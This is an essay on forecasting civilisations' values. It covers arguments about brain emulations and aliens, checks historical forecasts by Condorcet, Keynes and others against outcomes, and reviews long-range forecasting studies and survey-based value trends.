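# Predicting the Values of Future and Other Civilisations

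## What it means to forecast a civilisation's values

Axiological futurism is the systematic study of how values could change in the future. The philosopher John Danaher named the field in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), though people had speculated about future morals long before. Writers on the subject use *values* to mean roughly what a person or society treats as worth pursuing or protecting, as shown by their words and choices. Such values change over time. For example, most societies long held slaves and women to be morally inferior to property-owning men, but that view lost most of its support over the 19th and 20th centuries. Some researchers have tried to predict how values will change next, and a few have guessed at the values of societies of computerised human minds and of civilisations on other planets.

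One such guess is that human minds running on computers would care about animals more than humans do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld suggests this in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*. These minds would not need meat or medicines, so they would have no reason to farm animals or test drugs on them. Oesterheld appeals to cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with their conduct and often ease it by adjusting the beliefs. People who eat meat therefore have a motive to think that animals matter little. Minds running on computers would lack this motive, so their concern for animals should grow.

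The argument is short, and a later item on Oesterheld's list is in tension with it. There he quotes a prediction that such minds, being poor and hard-working, would move back towards the values of farming societies and object less to violence against animals. Neither prediction is stated precisely enough to check, so nobody can tell which is right.

### Emulations

An *emulation*, or *em*, is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. An em would have the memories and mental habits of the person scanned, and it could learn, work and make friends. Its operators could also make a million copies of it or move it to faster hardware to speed up its thinking.

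Oesterheld distinguishes ems from artificial intelligence built without a human model, and he finds it plausible that such AI will come first and prevent an age of ems. Ems still attract forecasters because they start out human, so forecasters can begin with what psychologists and economists know about people, a starting point they don't have for aliens.

### What a forecast must specify

"Ems will care more about animals" leaves open whose values it describes, which of their values, by what date and on what conditions.

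A forecast of ems' values might describe the average em or the ems with the most power. Even the average is ambiguous when some people have been copied a million times, because it depends on whether each copy counts separately. In an invented example, engineers scan 1,000 people, 900 of whom care deeply about animals. Employers then run ten copies of each of those 900 and a million copies of each of the other 100. Nine in ten of the original people care deeply about animals, but fewer than one in ten thousand of the ems do.

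A forecast of average opinion would also miss differences in power. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of a society of brain emulations, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson expects faster ems to have higher status and thinks that voting weighted by speed could work where one vote per em would not. A fast minority might then outvote a slow majority. Hanson also expects biological humans to live on comfortably at the margins of em society. They would presumably still eat, so what happens to farm animals could depend more on these humans than on any em.

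"Care about" is also vague. Danaher divides a system of values into a list of what is good and bad, a view of which beings count morally, a ranking of all these, and an attitude towards them, such as maximising or protecting. Ems could believe that animals count morally and still rank them so low that no animal's life improves.

People's *stated* values, the ones they would report, can also differ from their *action-guiding* values, which settle their choices. Their *idealised* values are those they would hold after learning more and reflecting in a way they accept. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates idealised values with a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a man's glass, unaware that the water is poisoned. Her stated preference is to drink, but her idealised preference is not to, since she would lose the desire if she knew about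 the poison. He raises the same question about meat. Most people find eating it acceptable, but many know little about factory farms and slaughterhouses, and their idealised values may already favour vegetarianism. If so, the forecast about ems could be true of stated values without identifying any difference in idealised ones, because the ems would say openly what humans would conclude on reflection.

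The words "in a way it accepts" are important in that definition because they rule out idealising people's values by a procedure they would reject. A mother might think that anyone who spent enough time with her son would come to put him ahead of all other children, and conclude that everyone's idealised values favour him. Few people would accept that procedure. Oesterheld admits that he is similarly tempted to assume environmentalists would come to share his view of nature if they thought harder about the suffering of wild animals, while they might assume that he would come to share theirs. The order in which people hear arguments can also affect their conclusions. Oesterheld cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which even professional philosophers judged thought experiments differently depending on which they saw first. If two sequences of good arguments would leave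 the same person with two different moralities, there is no single set of idealised values to forecast.

A forecast also needs a date, which matters unusually much for emulated minds (ems). According to the essay *the future of values*, ems would begin as close replicas of human minds, with human values, but this would probably not last. Competition would favour some ems over others, and people would be motivated and able to edit ems into more useful workers, which might mean editing what they want. Hanson also expects strong competition but less editing, since he assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks. On either account, a forecast could be right for the first month and wrong later. The forecaster must also specify whether the date is in human or em time. Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences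 a thousand years in one calendar year, and he roughly estimates that the whole era might last one or two calendar years.

The conditions a forecast depends on are the easiest part of it to leave out. Hanson's forecasts assume that ems are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and that governments regulate little. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation, so he has reservations about Hanson's predictions. A critic writing on Econlib (2016), an economics website, questioned a different assumption. He argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory covers this. If employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he wrote, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

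Stating the condition also helps prevent forecasters from mistaking an effect within one scenario for an equal effect on the overall forecast. For example, a forecaster might give a 50 per cent chance that some future society will protect animals strongly, and think an age of ems would raise that chance to 60 per cent. If she gives such an age a 10 per cent chance and keeps her estimate for all other futures at 50 per cent, her overall probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, an increase of only one percentage point.

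### Instruments for describing values

Two forecasters can disagree usefully only if they describe values in the same terms, and social scientists have developed several vocabularies for this. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values distinguishes ten broad aims, including security, achievement, benevolence and universalism, and arranges them in a circle where neighbouring aims are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgements to five psychological dimensions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), with liberty as a possible sixth. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel map countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on survival and security to one on self-expression.

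None of these three instruments has a separate dimension for concern for animals. Such concern would show up partly under Schwartz's universalism, which includes protecting nature, and partly under the care foundation. The Inglehart-Welzel map, which Oesterheld calls probably the best known of the few maps of human values, has no axis for it. All three instruments rely heavily on questionnaires, so they measure the stated values of ordinary respondents better than what guides the decisions of powerful people.

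### Forecasting and endorsing

A person can predict that a value will spread without thinking that it should. Danaher distinguishes the predictive question of how values will or probably will change from the normative question of how they ought to change. He compares the predictive futurist to a historian of science, who can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things released) without believing in it.

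When a forecast is unpleasant, it is easy to confuse predicting values with approving of them. Hanson writes that ems would "reject many of the values we hold dear", and readers have wanted to know whether he approves. In an exchange with a critic on Econlib, he replied that he had written as "an expert on facts, not on values". When pressed to rate some futures from 0 to 10, he gave a 2 to humanity carrying on without AI until it died out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage, and a 4.9 to reaching it with biological humans going extinct a year later. The critic was appalled. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the total value of the future is enormous. Their argument over the ratings has no bearing on whether ems would work long hours or care about animals, though the critic's complaint about which people get copied does.

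People sometimes draw moral conclusions from forecasts. Danaher mentions American judges who have based constitutional rulings partly on a wish to be on the right side of history. That reasoning assumes that later values tend to be better, which a forecast alone cannot show. Jim Buhler, who has written a series of essays on which values will control the future, questions this assumption in a discussion below *Predicting what future people value*. He argues that the process shaping future values may not tend toward wisdom, and that someone who sees where it leads may want to change its course.

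### How much anyone can foresee

Opinions differ widely on how well a civilisation's values can be forecast. Oesterheld thinks arguments about the values of ems should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most", and that this limit applies even more strongly to arguments about other civilisations. Buhler, in *Predicting what future people value*, considers the research worthwhile and tractable. Hanson holds that standard social science can support detailed forecasts if one accepts the assumptions. Sceptics expect our descendants' values either to resemble ours or to differ in ways nobody can predict, so that research is wasted in both cases.

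Buhler set out that sceptical view to reject it. He argued that values have changed markedly through history and that people should be wary of the end-of-history illusion, the tendency to suppose that change has more or less stopped with oneself. In a comment under the essay, he has since reported more sympathy for a version of the sceptics' position. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), he explores whether judgements about how to improve the distant future are reliable at all. He calls himself clueless about whether a future under alien control would be better or worse than one under human control, meaning that he has no definite probability to offer, not even 50%.

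Danaher has a different aim. He accepts that futurists are notorious for getting things wrong, and asks them to map the range of possible value systems and the routes between them so that people can plan for more than one future. Such a map can be useful even if it doesn't assign a probability to any route.

### Why anyone needs such forecasts

Much long-term planning already includes a forecast of values, usually an unexamined one. Danaher observes that researchers who study catastrophic risk often imagine huge technological change but assume that human values will stay about the same. He adds that even people who are sure present values are correct have a reason to forecast, since they will want to protect those values. Forecasting is more urgent for anyone who wants to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as MacAskill (2025) recommends in *Better Futures*, because what the survivors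 want will strongly influence what they build.

In a recent example from Google DeepMind, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how social norms might evolve in a population that uses AI often. They warn of value lock-in, in which a society's values become very hard to change for a very long time. The risk arises when developers align AI systems with people's values (train them to act on those values) without allowing for the values to change.

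Oesterheld gives a stranger reason in a 2017 paper, which starts from a game in which 20 people, unable to communicate, each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $5 if all choose selfishly and $38 if all choose generously. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by choosing selfishly. But if the players think very much alike, one player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, and Oesterheld concludes that each should be generous. He extends this argument to a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that reason as we do and can never meet us. By furthering their values here, we would gain evidence that they are furthering ours where they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the paper, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, and its *Overview* of the work says it is not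 currently a CLR research priority.

Everyone in the game wants dollars, but with distant civilisations somebody has to guess what counts as a gift. Some values would make a gift impossible. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, all of whom are out of our reach. He doesn't think the guess has to be exact, since people help one another every day without being able to describe even their own values in full. But it does have to cover the values that distant agents hold about faraway places. For example, many people who favour legal cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter started using it. A civilisation in another part of the universe that wanted to help them would need to know their view of the law but could ignore their feelings about their daughter.

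## Old forecasts of values checked against what happened

People have published forecasts of values for more than two centuries, and several can now be checked. To score one, a reader needs the original wording, a predicted date and an agreed sign that the change has happened. Old forecasters often left out the date and the sign. A forecast is too vague to score if two fair-minded readers could look at the same history and disagree about whether it came true.

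### Condorcet on slavery, women and war

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, ended his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795) with a chapter on the future, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*. He argued that people predict natural events from laws, or from past experience when they don't know the laws. He saw no reason why a philosopher could not predict morals in the same way, so long as he claimed no more certainty than his observations allowed. Condorcet traced wrongdoing to bad laws and to people misjudging their own interests, so he concluded that better knowledge would make people behave better.

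Condorcet expected the slave trade to end. Planters were starting to grow sugar cane in Africa, and he thought this would stop the "shameful robbery" that was depopulating the continent, presumably because merchants would no longer need to ship Africans to plantations in the Americas. He noted that some people in Britain had already set an example, and he looked forward to a time when slaves would exist only "in history and upon the stage". He was right about the direction of law and opinion, since the Atlantic trade ended in the 19th century and slavery is now illegal almost everywhere. He was wrong about sugar, because planters in Cuba and Brazil kept buying Africans until governments stopped the trade. Slavery has also not disappeared, because forced labour continues illegally.

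Condorcet called for "the total annihilation of the prejudices" behind unequal rights for men and women, and found nothing in women's bodies, intellects or moral feelings to justify the inequality. French women first voted in 1945, a century and a half after his book appeared, and women can now vote in nearly every country that holds elections. He was right about the direction of change, but the prejudices have not disappeared, and because he gave no date, nobody can say whether the change he called for is late.

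Condorcet predicted that the first wars to disappear would be those that rulers fought over supposed hereditary rights. He was right, as European states no longer fight over who should inherit a throne. His broader claim, that people would learn "by degrees" to see war as the most terrible of crimes, is too vague to score. He also expected people to judge their duty to have children by the happiness of those children and to stop valuing a larger population for its own sake. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world, but parents may have had other reasons for having fewer children.

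Readers less often recall his failed predictions. He predicted the "speedy" downfall of the religions of the East, which still have well over a billion followers. He thought the time was "doubtless approaching" when Europeans would respect the independence of African and Asian peoples, but European states went on to conquer nearly all of Africa. He named only one event that might frustrate his hopes for Asia, a new invasion by the Tartars, and he ruled it out.

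### Keynes on money and work

The economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression, partly to counter the pessimism of the time. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. This requires compound growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. With four years to go, his prediction about wealth has proved right, as average incomes in Britain and the United States are roughly four to six times their 1930 level after inflation.

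Keynes thought this wealth could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. The wealth arrived anyway, so the failure of these conditions is a weak excuse for what the rest of the forecast got wrong.

Keynes based his forecast of values on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel *absolute* needs whatever their neighbours have, but they feel *relative* needs only because meeting those needs would put them above others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on other things. They would still want some work to feel content, and he suggested that three hours a day, or a fifteen-hour week, would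 be enough. They would also come to think it "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" to love money as a possession rather than for what it buys.

Keynes's prediction about work will be wrong unless something drastic happens by 2030. Full-time employees in Britain and the United States still typically work 35 to 40 hours a week or more. If an hour's work now produces six times as much as it did in 1930, a fifteen-hour week would pay for twice the standard of living that a 45-hour week paid for then. Most people have taken far more of the gain as income than as free time, as one would expect if relative needs matter as much as Keynes feared.

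His prediction about the love of money is harder to judge. He warned that people would have to go on treating avarice as a god "for at least another hundred years", so the change isn't due before 2030. He also said it would come when accumulating wealth was no longer of high social importance, so if people still admire the rich in 2050, a defender can say that this condition hasn't been met. On the evidence so far, he was wrong, because many people have had most of the promised wealth for decades and few of them regard the pursuit of more as an illness.

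Keynes had some evidence of what wealth does to people, but he set it aside. He called the rich of his day "our advance guard" and thought that most of those without ties or duties had failed disastrously to live well. Yet he felt sure that everyone else would use their wealth differently.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted that cultures would become "increasingly sensate". The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin had used *sensate* for cultures that trust what the senses can perceive. Kahn and Wiener explained the term with a long list of adjectives, including secular, pragmatic, contractual and hedonistic. According to *The future between leisure and alienation*, an article on the book, they reached the forecast by extending several linked trends that had lasted for centuries.

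The secular part came true in Western Europe and, more slowly, in the United States, where the share of people who report no religion has risen from about one in twenty around 1970 to more than a quarter. It did not hold worldwide. Iran's 1979 revolution, for example, put clerics in power. "Hedonistic" is too vague to check, since Kahn and Wiener offered no measure of it.

They also hedged. In *The Year 2000*, a look back at their book, the historian of religion Marty (2012) quotes their expectation that "a variety of strange religions" would spring up and probably fail to explain the universe anew. They added that many philosophers of history expected a new religious stage to follow the sensate one. Marty lists Pentecostalism, alternative medicine and the New Mysticism among the signs that other-worldly belief survived, and concludes that the secular and religious scenarios both thrive.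 Sorokin had looked at the same culture and predicted the opposite. In a passage quoted in *Critic of the Sensate Culture*, he wrote of a "dying Sensate culture" and a coming age of more spiritual values. Supporters of either forecast can cite some evidence, since Pentecostal churches are growing while church attendance in Europe is falling.

Another attempt was *Values and the Future* (1969), edited by the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher. According to a review in the magazine Reason, its contributors tried to forecast how new technology would affect American values up to the year 2000. The book also included a questionnaire on the subject. Asking a panel which values will gain support gives a clearer answer than an essay does, but checking that answer would require measurements of the same values, made in the same way, in the late 1960s and in 2000.

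Rescher himself admitted that it was "far from clear" how anyone could draw a picture of the world a generation ahead. 

Rescher's *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* (1967) started from a list of "Values and Rights" drawn up by the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of American scholars. The list emphasised social values and ability and omitted traditional virtues of character. If this was a forecast that Americans would care less about character, it is too vague to score. Rescher also looked for changes that future policymakers "must implement", so his paper mixed prediction with advice.

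The year-2000 forecasters did not work independently. Kahn and Wiener contributed to the commission whose list Rescher used. Its chairman, the sociologist Daniel Bell, also expected the culture to become more hedonistic, because longer lives would make people more concerned with staying young. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

Condorcet's forecasts about slavery and Kahn and Wiener's about religion were most accurate where they extended a change that had already begun. Keynes was less accurate when he inferred a new value from new circumstances, as was Condorcet when he inferred that enlightened Europeans would respect Africans' independence. A few famous cases can't establish a rule, but most forecasts about ems also infer new values from new circumstances. Oesterheld's argument about animals, for example, is that ems would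 lose a belief because they had lost the motive for it, much as Keynes thought that people would stop admiring avarice once they no longer needed it.

### The forecasts people remember

Arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible usually rest on hand-picked examples. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that supporters list predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list failures. Wiener's obituary in the New York Times, which Marty quotes, listed home computers and pocket phones among his successful predictions. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal Daedalus on the commission's work, Bell had already complained that people forget the predicted gadgets that never appear, such as a newspaper that would come out of the television set.

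This kind of memory can make guesswork look like foresight. Suppose 1,000 writers each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. About 31 will get all five right, and later readers who know only those 31 will think them remarkable. The real pool of forecasts is also large. In *The Year 2000 and All That*, the sociologist Nisbet (1968) counted at least four books on the year 2000 in twelve months and could not guess the number of articles.

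Loose wording gives readers more room to judge a forecast generously or harshly. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays on his forecast, Pecchi and Piga say he imagined that people would work "no more than fifteen hours a week" by 2030. Keynes himself wrote, less firmly, that such a week "may put off the problem for a great while". People also drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. At one of the commission's meetings, the scientist Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 projection of 165 million Americans by 1990. The country had 190 million by 1965. The projection had assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but Revelle said everybody ignored that condition.

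Some forecasters also campaigned for the outcomes they predicted. Condorcet was an extraordinary advocate of women's rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Feminism*. If his writing helped to bring those rights about, the success of his forecast is partly evidence of his influence rather than his foresight. The political scientist Fred Iklé reminded the commission that forecasts can also make themselves false, as when a warning of a population explosion leads people to prevent one. Neither effect can occur when a forecast is about a civilisation that will never hear of it.

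Even careful forecasters can overlook a change in values. Iklé admired the methods of *Recent Social Trends*, an American survey from the 1930s, and found its projections much like those of his own day. But he found no mention of adolescents or beatniks in it. Paul Ylvisaker, who served on a commission with Iklé, pointed out that the commission had no young people on it either.

### Expert forecasts over 25 years

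Researchers can avoid memory bias by recording many forecasts in advance and scoring all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for testing forecasts of up to five years, but he also collected some longer ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked on the topic professionally, which gave them 15 nuclear experts across the two years and nine border experts. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a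 minute on each country.

The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The researchers compared people's forecasts with those of two simple baseline models. One always predicted no change. The other gave every case the same probability of change, equal to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

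| | Nuclear: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts and generalists both beat the two rules at 10 and 25 years, the experts by a wide margin. Over 25 years, the experts assigned an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for generalists. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

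The nuclear result could in principle justify a large change of mind. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that experts gave a probability of at least 30 per cent in 82 per cent of the cases where the country went nuclear within five years, and in only 4 per cent of the cases where it did not. A forecast that high was about 20 times as likely if the country was going to go nuclear as if it wasn't (the *likelihood ratio*). Such a forecast would raise a starting probability of 2 per cent to about 30 per cent. But the 82 per cent comes from nine of eleven experts judging a single country, Pakistan, in 1997.

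The whole nuclear record contains nearly as little evidence. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance of success. The scores also depended on events that could have gone differently. The nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, against the generalists' 13 per cent. They scored better because no war came, and would have scored worse if one had.

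Forecasting values is probably more like forecasting border changes than nuclear proliferation. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs particular technology and strong motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. A society's values can also change in many ways, and no event as clear as a nuclear test shows that they have. The nuclear experts also knew about particular countries. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an em society or an alien civilisation.

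Accuracy on borders also fell faster. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in the errors beyond 25 years and projected that, soon after the 50-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50 per cent. French women got the vote about 150 years after Condorcet's prediction about them.

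## What long-running surveys can predict

People who forecast values in the 1960s had few measurements to start from. Since then, social scientists have repeatedly asked the public the same questions. Interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) have asked Americans about moral issues since 1972. Researchers for the World Values Survey have worked in more than a hundred countries since it began in 1981, and they scheduled its eighth round for 2024 to 2026.

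These surveys use a new sample of people each time, so they track populations rather than individuals, and on some subjects they do this precisely. Two teams, one in 1999 and the other in 2002, asked people in 22 countries how often they attended religious services. Inglehart and Welzel report in *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) that the share answering "never" or "practically never" differed by an average of only 3.5 percentage points.

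### Why an average moves

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs to know what has been causing it. People may change their minds because they hear a good argument or grow older. An event such as a recession may push everyone in the same direction for a while, which researchers call a *period effect*. The average can also move when nobody changes their mind, because young adults replace old people who held different views. Researchers call this *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is the people born in a given span of years.

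Cohort replacement is the easiest of these to forecast, since birth and death rates change slowly and pollsters can already compare the views of young and old people. Suppose 80 per cent of people entering adulthood hold some view, compared with 40 per cent of the adults who die. If newcomers replace 2 per cent of adults each year, support rises by 0.02 × (80 − 40) = 0.8 percentage points a year.

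That rate falls over time because the people who die in later years come from cohorts with more supporters. If support rises evenly from 40 per cent in the oldest cohort to 80 per cent in the youngest, and new cohorts match the youngest, average support starts at 60 per cent, reaches about 75 per cent after 25 years and levels off at 80 per cent after 50.

There is also a limit to how fast cohort replacement can change opinion. At 2 per cent a year, it can raise support for a view by at most 2 points a year, and only if every newcomer holds the view and everyone who dies rejects it. In Gallup polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. For replacement alone to explain this, support would have to be about 85 points higher among newcomers than among those who died. Many Americans must therefore have changed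 their minds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) likewise concludes that American moral opinion has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain.

Inglehart's *Cultural Evolution* (2018) describes tolerance of gay people spreading in two stages. It first spread slowly, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once it seemed to be the dominant norm in rich countries, people who wanted to conform began to adopt it, and it spread much faster. A forecaster who had measured only the generation gap would have predicted the direction of change correctly but greatly underestimated its speed.

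### A forecast from 1971

In 1971, Inglehart made a forecast based on a generation gap in values, and he checked it in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008). In 1970, interviewers in six West European countries asked people to choose the most important goals for their society. Inglehart called people *materialists* if they chose goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order, and *post-materialists* if they chose goals such as free speech and more say in government. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

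He explained the gap by hypothesising that people give priority to whatever is scarce and that their basic values change little after they reach adulthood. Europeans who grew up after the war could take survival for granted, so they would go on caring more about self-expression even if times became harder. The rival explanation was that people become more materialist as they age. In that case the young of 1970 would come to resemble their grandparents, and society as a whole would not change.

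Over the next 35 years, most of the cohorts became slightly less materialist, and none became more so. Bad economic times pushed all of them towards materialism, but only temporarily. In the six countries together, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one.

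This is a better record than most forecasters of the year 2000 can show, because people answered the same questions before and after. Still, the success was in predicting the direction of change rather than its timing. Inglehart wrote in 1971 only that a transformation "may be taking place", and he gives the calculation that the two groups would become equal in size within about four decades in the 2008 article. Such data also cannot fully separate ageing from other causes, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Ageing could have made people more materialist while conditions at the time made everyone less materialist by the same amount. The case for Inglehart's explanation rests partly on its being simpler.

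By 2006 the shift toward post-materialist values had slowed. Europeans born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the two decades before them, which Inglehart blamed on rising inequality, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. He expected the average to keep moving for about two more decades as the remaining pre-war cohorts died, and then to stop unless life became more secure again.

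### Wealth and the cultural map

Inglehart and Welzel extended this idea to the whole world, using the map of values described earlier. In their theory, industrialisation moves a society from traditional towards secular-rational values. Later, wealth and office work move it from survival towards self-expression values, because people grow up secure and get used to thinking for themselves at work. Inglehart and Welzel think economic collapse can reverse these changes, as in most of the former Soviet republics in the 1990s. They also think a country's religious and political history has a lasting effect on its values, so rich countries need not become alike.

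In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), they predicted where 122 societies would stand in the survey round of 2005–2006. Social scientists rarely publish such forecasts before the data exist. For countries already in the survey, Inglehart and Welzel took the past score and added a trend. For the others they used formulas, of which this is the one for self-expression:

score = 0.143 + 0.031 × income + 1.375 × zone − 0.018 × years of communist rule

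Income is in thousands of dollars per person in 2000. The zone figure represents cultural heritage, and measures how far countries with a similar history usually score above or below what their economies and any communist past would suggest. Kenya had an income of about $1,000 a person, no communist past and the sub-Saharan zone figure of −0.41, so its predicted score was 0.143 + 0.031 − 0.564 = −0.39. Forty years of communist rule would lower a country's score by 0.72, about as much as an extra $23,000 of income per person would raise it.

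Inglehart and Welzel also predicted answers to particular questions. They expected 57 per cent of Americans and 6 per cent of Danes to say that religion was very important in their lives.

Inglehart and Welzel had tested similar formulas on 64 societies from the 1999–2001 round. The average error was 0.36, on axes running from about −2 to +2. For the 12 societies new to the survey it was 0.34, whereas guessing the worldwide average for each would have given an error of 0.99. The test was easier than it sounds, because they seem to have fitted the formulas' weights to the same 64 sets of scores they then "predicted".

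They compared their formulas with random guesses, but the no-change rule that Tetlock and colleagues used is harder to beat. Countries' scores in one round correlate with their scores in the next at 0.95 for self-expression and 0.92 for secular values. Squared, these correlations mean that the previous score accounts for about 90 and 85 per cent of the variation between countries, while the trial formulas accounted for 84 and 80 per cent. The theory therefore adds little to predictions of where a country will rank today if its position five years ago is known. It is more useful for countries that nobody has surveyed.

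Nobody seems to have published a country-by-country check of the 2005 predictions. Inglehart and Welzel did find the map from 2005–2007 so similar to the previous one that "one might think they are the same". This indirectly supports the forecasts that started from a country's past score, but it does little to show whether security causes values to change, because the maps would also look similar if values had not changed.

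The scores seem to reflect more than what people like to tell interviewers. Countries where people valued self-expression unusually highly in 1990, given how democratic their governments had been in the mid-1980s, moved furthest towards democracy in the following years. The scores accounted for just over half of the differences in how far countries moved.

### Countries moving apart

National values diverged between 1981 and 2022, according to a study summarised in *World Value Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. The study used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in every round over that period. The gaps between national averages tended to grow on 27 of the questions. The trend across all 40 was small, but it held up when the researchers restricted the analysis to countries that had taken part in many rounds. This suggests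 that wealth does not push every society along the same path, since values should then have become more alike as poor countries caught up.

The largest changes concerned tolerance and obedience. From the first round to the last, the spread between countries' answers grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

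Growing gaps between countries' values don't by themselves refute the idea that all countries follow a single path, because those that started first would pull ahead before the others caught up. A better test is to compare places with similar incomes, such as Hong Kong and Canada, where average income rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Inglehart and Welzel's formula allows Hong Kong to start lower, but it assumes that each extra thousand dollars has the same effect everywhere. Across the whole sample, richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but the researchers found no clear link between wealth and distinctive values in Asia or Africa.

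Wealth still matters, since countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period. But neighbouring countries have grown more alike, and the link between geographic distance and difference in values roughly doubled in strength over the seven survey rounds. This evidence counts against a theory in which wealth alone eventually gives every country values like Sweden's. It fits Inglehart and Welzel's version better, provided that a society's history affects both its starting values and how strongly they respond to wealth.

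Forecasting that countries will keep diverging would also be rash. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but how far apart they were did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

National averages can also mislead anyone forecasting humanity's values. Inglehart points out in *Cultural Evolution* that nearly all of the most secular countries have birth rates well below replacement, and that more people hold traditional religious views than ever before. Every country could become more secular while the world became more religious, if the populations of the religious countries grew fast enough.

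### Views that are easier to defend

Economic security doesn't explain why opinion within one country moves quickly on some issues and slowly on others. The Swedish researchers Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson have proposed that the difference depends on the arguments available to each side. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* sets out their *moral argument theory*. The theory assumes that people regularly hear others argue about moral issues, and that they are more likely to change their minds when they hear the kind of argument they care about. It also assumes that liberals and conservatives both care about arguments from harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments from purity, loyalty or authority matter mainly to conservatives. Finally, it assumes that on most issues one side has an *argument advantage*, meaning that it can more easily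 draw on the arguments both groups care about.

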